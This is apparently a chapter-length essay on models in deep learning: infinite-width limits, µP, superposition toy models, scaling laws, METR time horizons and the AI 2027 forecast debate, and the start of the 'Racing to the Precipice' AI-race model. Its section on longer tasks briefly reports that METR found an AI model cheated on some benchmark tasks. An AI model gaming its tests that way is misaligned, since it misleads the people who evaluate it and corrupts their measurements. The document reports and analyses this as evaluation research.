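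The product K(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′), called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much training on one example changes the answer for another. Jacot and colleagues proved that at infinite width K does not depend on the random start and stays constant during training. If the loss is the squared error, the list e of errors on the training examples then follows

de/dt = −Ke

up to a constant. The errors split into separate patterns, each of which shrinks as e^(−λt) at its own rate λ. After five units of time, a pattern with λ = 1 has shrunk to 0.7 per cent of its original size, while one with λ = 0.01 is still at 95 per cent. If the slow patterns are mostly noise in the data, it makes sense to stop training early, as engineers often do.

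The drawback is that g(x) never changes. In a real network, training changes the hidden neurons until they respond to features, which are useful properties of the input, such as edges or fur in a photograph. In the infinite network, the features stay as they were at the random start, and training improves only how the network combines them.

In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues calculated the predictions of an infinitely wide version of a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It classified 77 per cent of the photographs correctly, about 6 points less than the finite network of the same design, while finite networks with the usual refinements exceeded 95 per cent. The gap is larger for tasks that consist mainly of learning features. For example, one early method of training on text gives each word a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. With a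 fixed kernel, the lists remain essentially random and don't separate American cities from states.

Some researchers think the simplified model is still useful for describing fine-tuning, in which engineers briefly train a finished language model on a small amount of new data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) cites recent evidence that the weights move so little during fine-tuning that the straight-line formula nearly holds. The simplified model can therefore be accurate for a network's fine-tuning even if it is inaccurate for the much longer training before it.

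### A different way to infinity

Norton warned that an infinite system can have properties that the finite ones approaching it lack. Neural networks add a further complication, because different ways of widening a network lead to different infinite networks. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, in effect divided the sum over neurons by n instead of √n and adjusted the training speed of each layer to match. With this scaling, changes of 1/√n in the weights would barely affect the output, so the weights have to change by about their own size, which also changes the features.

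Yang and Hu proved that, within a broad family of set-ups, if training neither blows up nor stands still as the width grows, the infinite network either learns features or has a fixed kernel, but never both. They then calculated the feature-learning limit exactly for the word task and for a task of recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. On both tasks it beat the fixed-kernel version and finite networks, which came closer to it as they grew wider. This convergence satisfies Laymon's condition for the ideal gas, which the fixed-kernel network fails in these tasks.

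This limit had a practical use. Before training a network, engineers must choose settings such as the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Finding good settings takes many trial runs, which are too expensive for a very large network. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports that under the usual set-up, the best learning rate for one simple network shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the width rose from 256 to 8,192. Under Yang and Hu's set-up, known as µP, the best rate for a width of 128 was also the best for 8,192. An engineer can therefore tune a small network and copy its settings to a large one.

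The largest test was on a version of the language model GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. The researchers chose its settings by searching on a network with 40 million weights, 168 times smaller. The search took 7 per cent as much computation as training the large model once.

| GPT-3, 6.7 billion weights | Original settings, re-run | Settings from the small network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on unseen text (lower is better) | 2.03 | 1.98 |
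| Last word of a passage, no examples given | 70.8% | 73.5% |
| Last word of a passage, several examples given | 77.1% | 74.7% |
| Likeliest continuation, several examples given | 66.4% | 72.4% |

The improvement cannot be attributed to the copied settings alone, because the researchers later found that the re-run had mistakenly used a different version of one component, and they had trained the new model with more precise arithmetic to stop it failing. A test on the older language model BERT-large, with 350 million weights, does not have this problem. Settings from a network of 13 million weights lowered its loss from 1.731 to 1.683, whereas settings copied under the usual set-up made training break down. Some settings do not carry over, notably those that keep a network from memorising its training examples, because the right values depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the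 network.

It is odd that settings tuned on a small network work on a large one, since the large network would be unnecessary if the two behaved identically. The method is useful only because the best learning rate settles at a modest width, while the network's answers keep improving at much greater widths. *Tensor Programs V* does not explain why the learning rate settles so much earlier. According to Simon and colleagues, later work suggests that a few summary statistics of the network settle quickly as it widens, and that these largely determine the best settings.

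The problem of choosing a limit also arises for depth, the number of layers. In the networks behind language models, each layer adds its output to a running total. Researchers can keep this total finite as layers are added by dividing each contribution by the number of layers or by the square root of that number. The two choices lead to different results, even in realistic networks, and Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which matters more.

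### Many features in few neurons

Width also matters because a network seems to need more features than it has neurons. In language models, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to find out what the network is doing. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, built a very small network to see how this could happen.

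Their network receives a list x of n features, compresses it into a shorter list h of m numbers and tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, with errors on more important features counting more.

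With five features and two dimensions, a network without the ReLU can do no better than keep the two most important features at right angles and drop the rest. The network with the ReLU does the same if all the features are always present. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the trained network kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues use the term "superposition" for storing more features than there are dimensions.

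The pentagon works because its errors are small or easy to remove. If one feature has the value 1 and its arrow has length 1, its two neighbours wrongly receive cos 72°, or 0.31, and the two features opposite receive −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative values. Negative constants in b can remove the 0.31 as well, though they also reduce the true feature's value unless the arrows are longer. The pentagon works less well when several features are present together. A feature that is present is the only one present in 66 per cent of cases if each feature is absent 90 per cent of the time, but in only 6 per cent if each is absent half the time.

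This network is highly artificial. Its designers chose the features and made them independent of one another, and it only reproduces its input. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the regular shapes were partly specific to the toy model and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The prediction worth testing was that language models also store features as overlapping directions, which researchers might be able to separate.

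In 2024 another team at Anthropic tried this on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. They used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express the model's internal activity as a combination of a few directions chosen from up to 34 million. Many of the directions matched something recognisable. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the team strengthened this direction, the model described itself as the bridge.

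The strengthening experiment is better evidence than the catalogue of directions. A sparse autoencoder is built to find rarely active directions, so it will find some whether or not the model uses them. Thomas Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that the method produces apparently meaningful features even from untrained networks with random weights. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions and so does not fit the picture of one direction per feature. Features do seem to overlap, as they do in the toy model, but the simple features its makers assumed are at best part of what language models contain.

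The toy model is also useful for testing measurement methods, because researchers know how many features they put into it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses it to check a method of measuring superposition with sparse autoencoders before applying that method elsewhere.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used nearly the same toy model to ask why larger networks have lower loss. They made some features common and others rare, as words are, and controlled the amount of superposition through a term in the training rule. With little superposition, the network stores about as many features as it has dimensions and leaves out the rest, so the loss depends on how common the omitted features are. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i^α, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the network's width. For α = 1.2, doubling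 the width reduces the loss by only 13 per cent.

With strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes from their overlaps. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width m halves the loss. This holds across a wide range of feature frequencies. Liu and colleagues report that four families of openly available language models show strong superposition and that their loss falls with width at about this rate. The result holds only if the network stores nearly every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes an intermediate state of the toy model in which features already overlap but the network still drops some of them.

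### Scaling laws

Engineers were using the relation between size and loss long before anyone derived it from a toy. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers), and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss on unseen text, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite text. This is a phenomenological model, like Boyle's law before anyone had explained it, and all five constants come from the fit.

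The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text. For roughly the same amount of computing, it could train a network a quarter of the size on 1.4 trillion tokens. For this smaller network, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94

after rounding, against 1.99 for Gopher. DeepMind built the smaller network, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests, including a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, where it scored 67.5 per cent to Gopher's 60. The formula had given the right direction for networks much larger than those it came from.

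The published constants in the Chinchilla scaling formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from the published graphs and found that the formula with those constants did not fit the data. The program that fitted the constants stopped too early, and rounding them for print added a further bias. The stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

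| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss of Gopher | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Predicted loss of Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Best size for Chinchilla's computing budget | 32 billion parameters | 73 billion parameters |
| Best amount of text for that budget | 3.0 trillion tokens | 1.3 trillion tokens |

Correcting the constants hardly changes the predicted losses, but it does change the recommended network size. The constants as printed imply a network less than half the size of the one DeepMind built, whereas the corrected formula agrees with the two other methods the company used. A formula can therefore predict the loss adequately without being adequate for deciding how to divide a budget between network size and training text, since many combinations of the two give nearly the same loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025)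 altered the original analysis in various ways and found that its main advice held up.

Other fits have been less reliable. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised engineers with ten times the computing power to make the network about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later advised increasing both about equally. Other researchers have since traced much of the disagreement to details such as which parameters Kaplan's team counted. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that such choices can change the conclusions considerably and that many papers do not report them.

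How far a formula can extrapolate accurately also depends on which networks it was fitted to. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a newer one on the same collection of training runs. When both were fitted to a full grid of network sizes and amounts of training text, their errors far outside the grid were about equal. When they were fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times the newer formula's. The Chinchilla formula fitted the full grid almost perfectly, but its error far outside the grid was about three times its error inside.

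### Predicting loss and predicting abilities

A model's loss has been easier to predict than its abilities. OpenAI reported in 2023 that, soon after GPT-4's training began, it had accurately forecast the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing. But most people care more about whether the model will be able to write a working program or pass an exam.

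A smooth improvement in a model's loss can produce a sudden improvement in one of its abilities. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be right. A model that gets each step right half the time solves the task about once in a thousand attempts. With 80 per cent accuracy per step, it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and with 95 per cent accuracy, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Someone who tested only small models would conclude that the ability was absent. Scoring each step separately removes the sudden jump in this example, but *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that better scoring reduces the irregularity without eliminating it.

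Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, collected existing results on how performance on particular tasks changes with loss. After the usual mathematical transformation, the points lay close to a straight line in only 39 per cent of cases. In others, performance improved suddenly or got worse as the loss improved, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

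Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues found a more hopeful result in the same year. If the training text stays the same, loss corresponds closely to ability even when engineers change the network's design or size. But companies keep changing the text they train on, so Lucas's warning about inflation and unemployment seems to apply. A relation between loss and ability that holds for one body of text may not hold for another.

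*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces simple formulas with a neural network trained to predict how other networks will perform from their loss on individual tokens instead of their average loss. Over 66 tasks, it did 44 per cent better than the S-shaped curves that researchers normally fit. The network is still a phenomenological model, but a more flexible one. Some forecasters don't use the loss and instead extend the trend in a measure of ability, such as the time horizons published by the research organisation METR.

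### What theorists expect

Simon and colleagues, fourteen theorists of deep learning, argue that the solvable cases are the beginnings of a real theory, which they call learning mechanics. They compare these cases to the hydrogen atom and the Ising model, and some of the cases predict aspects of how ordinary networks behave. For example, suppose the loss near its lowest point is a simple bowl with curvature c. Each training step at learning rate η then multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. If c is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training diverges. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit on curvature is 200, and at a curvature of 210 each step increases the distance by 10 per cent.

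When researchers train real networks on all the examples at once, the curvature along the steepest direction usually rises until it is close to 2/η, then stays there while the loss keeps falling. The bowl predicts this threshold very well but is quite wrong about what happens there. Theorists have since explained the difference by adding a term the bowl leaves out, which pushes the weights towards flatter regions whenever they start to swing. This is de-idealisation much as van der Waals practised it, and Simon and colleagues say the resulting predictions closely match experiments. Why the curvature rises is still unknown for realistic networks.

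Work on infinite networks rests on a broader assumption, which many theorists believe, that a practical network is a rough version of an infinite one, as a climate model with coarse grid cells is a rough version of the continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has made it precise or proved it. They say it would be refuted by a general benefit of being finite that engineers could not get in any other way. The choice of limit also matters, because a network with infinitely many parameters can fit a fixed amount of text perfectly and so cannot show how loss changes with size. To study scaling laws, theorists have to let the network and the amount of text grow together.

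Physicists can calculate which details become negligible in the Ising model and how quickly, but no comparable calculation exists for neural networks. Large networks with different designs seem to develop similar internal representations, even when some are trained on pictures and others on text, which suggests that many details are unimportant. But a 2026 study that Simon and colleagues cite found that the apparent similarity depends heavily on how one measures it.

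Simon and colleagues concede that today's solvable models each capture only part of what real networks do, and that a full account of language models will take considerable time. In the meantime, they expect theory to help with separate problems, as µP does with learning rates. They also think a theory of scaling laws should be able to predict the exponents, such as Chinchilla's α and β, before the networks are trained. Liu and colleagues' toy model comes fairly close for α. If engineers increase depth in proportion to width m, the number of parameters N grows as m cubed, so a loss that falls as 1/m falls as 1/N^0.33, near the fitted exponent of 0.35. If they increase only the width, the same argument gives an exponent of 0.5. Simon and colleagues list superposition as one of several candidate explanations, and say that none can yet reliably predict the exponents across realistic cases.

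## Forecasting AI progress: the time-horizon model of AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research in 2027 and soon build machines far more intelligent than people. One of its supporting documents forecast when AI could take over the companies' programming. Like the scaling laws for language models, this forecast is a phenomenological model. It extends a trend in the research organisation METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

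### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its 80 per cent horizon is defined in the same way for an 80 per cent success rate. METR found that the longest 50 per cent horizon of any system had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

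A system with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much sooner than a person would, so the horizon is not the length of time it can work alone. The horizon also does not imply an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50 per cent horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

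To get these figures, METR pays specialists to do the tasks against the clock and averages their successful times. The AI system then attempts each task several times. METR assumes that its chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the fit gave 12 hours at 50 per cent but only about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80 per cent.

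The measure idealises in several ways. It treats the time a person needs for a task as the task's difficulty for a machine. The tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards of success. The specialists who were timed knew little about each project beforehand, so METR compares them to new hires rather than experienced staff.

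In March 2026 METR (2026) published a study of how much its modelling choices affect its results. It had just corrected a mistake that had raised recent 50 per cent horizons by up to a fifth. The study found that the fitted curve reacts too strongly to failures on very easy tasks. The formula gives such failures almost no probability, so a few of them make the whole curve shallower. Changing Opus 4.6's record to show success on every task under 15 minutes lowered its 50 per cent horizon from 12 hours to 9, although the changed record was strictly better. The same change almost doubled its 80 per cent horizon.

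Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raised 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. Leaving out the 34 tasks that METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon to about 7 hours. Where METR had no usable human times, a researcher estimated the task's length, and only about four fifths of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true value. The largest uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the collection, and is often a factor of two in either direction.

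An error of that size matters less for a long trend than for one measurement. If horizons double every few months, overestimating a horizon by a factor of two moves a forecast date by only a few months. The same error matters much more when trying to tell from a few recent measurements whether the doubling time is changing.

### From fifteen minutes to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) forecasts when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder". It defines this as a system with which the company could use 5 per cent of its computing power to run thirty agents for every human research engineer it has, each doing the coding in AI research thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer.

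Their simpler method starts from the 80 per cent horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 minutes, and estimates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's central estimate of the required horizon was six weeks of work. Lifland's was ten years, largely because METR's tidy tasks are easier than real ones, and his range ran from one month to 1,200 years. They chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, between the seven months that METR had found for the period since 2019 and the 3.5 months suggested by a few data points since 2024. They then added about four months for making the system cheap and fast enough, subtracted about one because companies have better models than they release, and allowed for AI speeding up the research.

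Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance to a constant doubling time, 45 per cent to one that keeps shrinking and 10 per cent to one that keeps growing. The simulation produced a median date in 2027 for both forecasters. Their overall forecasts, which also allowed for influences outside the model, were later, at 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic.

For the accelerating case, they assumed that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes T₀, the next take 0.9T₀, 0.81T₀ and so on, so n doublings take

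t = T₀(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T₀(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

Solving for n gives n = ln(1 − 0.1t/T₀)/ln 0.9. Since n doublings multiply the starting horizon H₀ by 2ⁿ, the horizon at time t is

H(t) = H₀(1 − 0.1t/T₀)^(ln 2/ln 0.9)

The exponent is about −6.6, so H grows without limit as t approaches 10T₀ and the bracket shrinks to zero. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in January 2029, whatever the starting horizon H₀.

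The choice of curve matters most for distant thresholds. Assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, the accelerating curve takes 29 months to reach Jurkovic's threshold of six weeks and 37 months to reach Lifland's threshold of ten years, before the other adjustments. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, reaching them takes 45 and 73 months.

### The critique

The forecast's write-up described the accelerating curve in a sentence but gave no equation. In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, derived one. Its prediction for 2030 was a negative number with an imaginary part, because the formula stops making sense after it reaches infinity. A Reddit user had changed the program's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was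 still the middle of 2026.

The date when the time horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the 10 per cent. Lifland and Jurkovic had not explained why they chose 10 per cent, and they used it in every accelerating run while varying most of the other numbers. titotal also found their arguments for acceleration weak. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them, but earlier releases would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another was that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less extra skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this for language models because they learn from examples, and there are far fewer worked examples of long projects.

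When run backwards with its central estimates, the model produced an accelerating curve that fitted METR's earlier measurements badly. It also implied that AI had sped up research since 2022 by much more than Jurkovic's own estimate of 3 to 30 per cent.

Even a good fit would have been weak evidence for the accelerating curve's forecast. titotal fitted that curve to METR's 11 points, then fitted a curve of a different shape with the same number of adjustable constants. The data gave no basis for choosing between them, yet by 2030 the accelerating curve gave an infinite horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months. The risk here is structural model error, as it is with climate models. METR had reported that a steady exponential fitted its data much better than a hyperbola, which also becomes infinite at a fixed date. That result does not rule out the accelerating curve, which can come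 as close to a steady exponential as the data require if each doubling takes only slightly less time than the last.

titotal finally drew six curves, each with a story about which measurements to trust. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. This is robustness analysis with a discouraging result, because the models do not share the prediction that people wanted from them.

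### What the authors conceded and what they defended

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and replied at length in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It traced much of the poor fit to a bug. The model assumed that AI was already making research 1.1 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. For the halfway point between the two, the program used the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, which is 0.87 and gives a multiplier of 1.87.

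Fixing the bug moved the median date by about nine months. This fix and other corrections, some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and some by the authors themselves, moved Lifland's median in this model from August 2027 to November 2029. The simulated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. The corrected accelerating curve also fitted past data much better, though the authors admitted that this was partly luck, since they had not checked the fit before publication.

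The AI 2027 forecasters defended their assumption of faster-than-exponential growth. They argued that if an AI system is better than people at tasks of every length, its success rate never drops below 80 per cent at any length, so its time horizon is infinite. An exponential curve never becomes infinite, so if such a system ever arrives, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. METR's original paper makes the same argument. The forecasters added that very long projects depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can manage a thousand-year project should need little extra skill for a two-thousand-year one.

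This argument supports eventual acceleration, but it doesn't support acceleration at horizons of minutes or hours, or the specific figure of 10 per cent per doubling. Lifland tested that figure against his intuitions about programming. Comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks suggested that each doubling should be about 7 per cent easier than the last, while comparing weeks with years suggested 30 per cent. He concluded that the curve accelerates too much at short horizons relative to long ones, but he found no better curve that was equally simple.

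In reply to the nanosecond example, the authors also argued that a much shorter horizon today would mean AI was at an earlier point on the curve, where doublings take longer, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. That seems right, but the adjustment makes the date at which the horizon becomes infinite depend even more on the current doubling time, which METR's data cannot determine precisely.

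### Whether to act on a flawed forecast

titotal objected most strongly to people basing life decisions on the model. Physicists, in titotal's view, want either strong theoretical reasons or a good match with existing data before they act on a model, and this one had neither. The better course is to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

The authors replied that everyone has to act on some view of when powerful AI will arrive. A student deciding whether to go to law school would pay several years of fees for a career that may look very different by the time she graduates. If she ignores AI, she is in effect assuming that powerful AI is far away. The authors claimed that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone", and compared their work to war games that rehearse an invasion of Taiwan, although nobody expects a war to follow the script.

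A separate argument for using flawed models rests on the consequences of being wrong. Someone who prepares for an early date that never comes may lose some savings or a few years of a career, but the losses could be far greater if the early date is right and nobody has prepared. There may also be no plan that suits every date, since a law that a government could pass in three years is quite different from one it could prepare over thirty. But acting on an early date can also do harm, because officials who raise a false alarm may not be believed next time.

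These arguments justify taking an early date seriously, which someone could do with any of titotal's first few curves. They don't justify treating 55 per cent, a frequency in a simulation, as the probability that a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2027. Thompson and Smith call this confusion living in model-land. Friedman's test of a theory, whether its predictions succeed, doesn't help the law student much either, because she has to choose before the main prediction can come true or fail.

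The forecast's history gives some support to both sides. Lifland's overall median of 2030, which included his intuitive adjustments, was much closer to the corrected model's November 2029 than to the original's August 2027, so his judgement had partly protected him from an error in his program. But titotal and Johnson could find errors only because the forecasters had published the program, and a hunch would have given them much less to check.

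### Three curves in May 2026

METR's best 80 per cent horizon in May 2026 was about three hours. The table shows the horizon on three curves, each starting at 15 minutes in April 2025. It leaves out the extra speed from AI-assisted research, which would have made little difference in the first year.

| | May 2026 | May 2027 | May 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling 4.5 months, each 10% shorter than the last | 2 hours 21 minutes | 52 hours | about 11 years of work |
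| Doubling every 4.5 months | 1 hour 51 minutes | 12 hours | 75 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 54 minutes | 3 hours | 10 hours |

The seven-month trend was furthest from METR's 2026 measurement, and the accelerating curve was closest. But the accelerating curve was only 27 per cent above the steady 4.5-month exponential, which is much less than the error in the measurement, so the measurement agrees with both. The two curves differ by a factor of more than four in May 2027 and nearly 300 in May 2028, and the 2026 measurement is not enough to decide which to trust for 2028.

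The start date also affects the comparison. Counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February 2025 instead of from April adds about 40 minutes to the accelerating curve's figure for May 2026. The choice also mattered when the AI Futures Project assessed GPT-5, which had an 80 per cent horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025. The project calculated a doubling time of about seven months counting from February and about four months counting from 1 April. The second figure seems to be a mistake, since GPT-5 was released on 7 August, 4.2 months after 1 April, which gives a doubling time of 5.3 months. Either way, the GPT-5 result could be read as supporting the old trend or a much faster one, depending on the start date.

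METR had also enlarged its collection of tasks in January, from 170 to 228, but it had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 long ones (METR, 2026). The new mix of tasks made the estimated trend faster. *METR Time Horizons* calculates from the new results that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding success) takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing and can no longer expand as quickly.

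*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the measurements cannot show such short-run changes. The error bars for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released 15 months later and is plainly better. In a post on the limitations of METR's original results, one of the original paper's main authors has also complained that people overstate their precision (METR (2026)).

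### The authors' own marks and later models

Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had been roughly 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027, and at 65 per cent of the pace one would arrive about a year later. This is consistent with the good result for May 2026, because the scenario moves faster than the central run of the model that supported it. The project had also published a graph of rising time horizons that many readers mistook for the model's output, although it came from a separate, simplified calculation with its own bug.

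At the end of 2025 the group replaced the original with a new model that starts its simulation in 2012, so that anyone can compare its results with what happened. It accounts for research getting harder as easy discoveries run out. In the accelerating case, the central estimate is now that each doubling takes 8 per cent less effort than the last. The forecast dates are later overall than in the original. According to METR's progress report for February 2026 (METR, 2026), one of its researchers has published a simplified version of the model.

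The group's estimate of the current doubling time has moved back and forth. It was 4.5 months in April 2025, between 5.5 and 6 in December, and back to between 4 and 4.5 in April 2026, when the forecast dates moved earlier again. Revising a forecast when new data arrive is sensible, but with error bars this wide, some of these revisions probably reflected noise. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls a straight line on a graph a great place for a forecast to start. For most of this period, the main difficulty was estimating the line's slope.

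### Longer tasks and real work

In 2026 the best systems reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and in May METR warned that 50 per cent horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR ignored those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of the three estimates reliable.

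In October the statistician Fithian (2026) questioned the time-horizon scale in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. AI 2027 starts from a horizon of 15 minutes, which is within the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder. Horizons could have grown quickly there without any acceleration in the underlying technology, and the next few doublings would have been harder than the last, whereas the accelerating curve assumes that each doubling is easier than the one before.

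On 20 November 2026, METR released an updated collection of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that AI did worse where success takes judgement. For example, METR asked the systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Lifland and Jurkovic's definition of a superhuman coder leaves out this sort of work. It covers carrying out experiments but not choosing them, although the wider story of *AI 2027* depends on both.

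Two other reports that month seemed to conflict. METR spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. It found, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads this as several months ahead of AI 2027's schedule. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found in data from OpenAI and Google that the tasks AI could complete inside those companies were much shorter than METR's chart or AI 2027 would suggest. At 80 per cent reliability, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than either predicted.

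Both findings could be correct. At Anthropic, people remained in charge and used AI mainly as an assistant, so research could speed up even though AI could not finish long projects alone. AI 2027 would then have been roughly right about the speed of research while relying on a measure that overstates what AI can do in real work. But Anthropic is only one company, and the scores come from its own version of a public index. METR's published report also omitted some of the findings behind its conclusions.

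By May 2027, the accelerating curve in the table gives a time horizon of 52 hours and the steady curve gives 12 hours, so it will be possible to test one against the other that year if METR can measure horizons that long. To time people on a single 52-hour task, METR would have to employ each of them for more than a week, and some would fail to finish.

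## Rational agents in models of AI risk

AI 2027 extends a measured trend, but two other well-known models of AI risk contain no measurements. They describe what perfectly rational agents would do. The agents are teams racing to build the first powerful AI in one model, and the AI itself in the other. Economists make a similar assumption when they treat firms as profit-maximising, but they can check their predictions against decades of employment records, whereas no records exist of how races to build superhuman machines usually end.

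### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives each team a skill level, a random number between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus s, so a team can make up for low skill by taking fewer precautions. The team with the highest score builds the first AI. This AI works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

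A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's working AI is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team minds losing as much as it minds a disaster. The teams settle on a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2, each know their own skill but not their rival's. If the rival sets its safety at half its skill, a team with skill x that chooses safety level s wins with probability x − s. It gets a working AI with probability s(x − s), which is largest at s = x/2. So if one team sets its safety at half its skill, the other does best to do the same.

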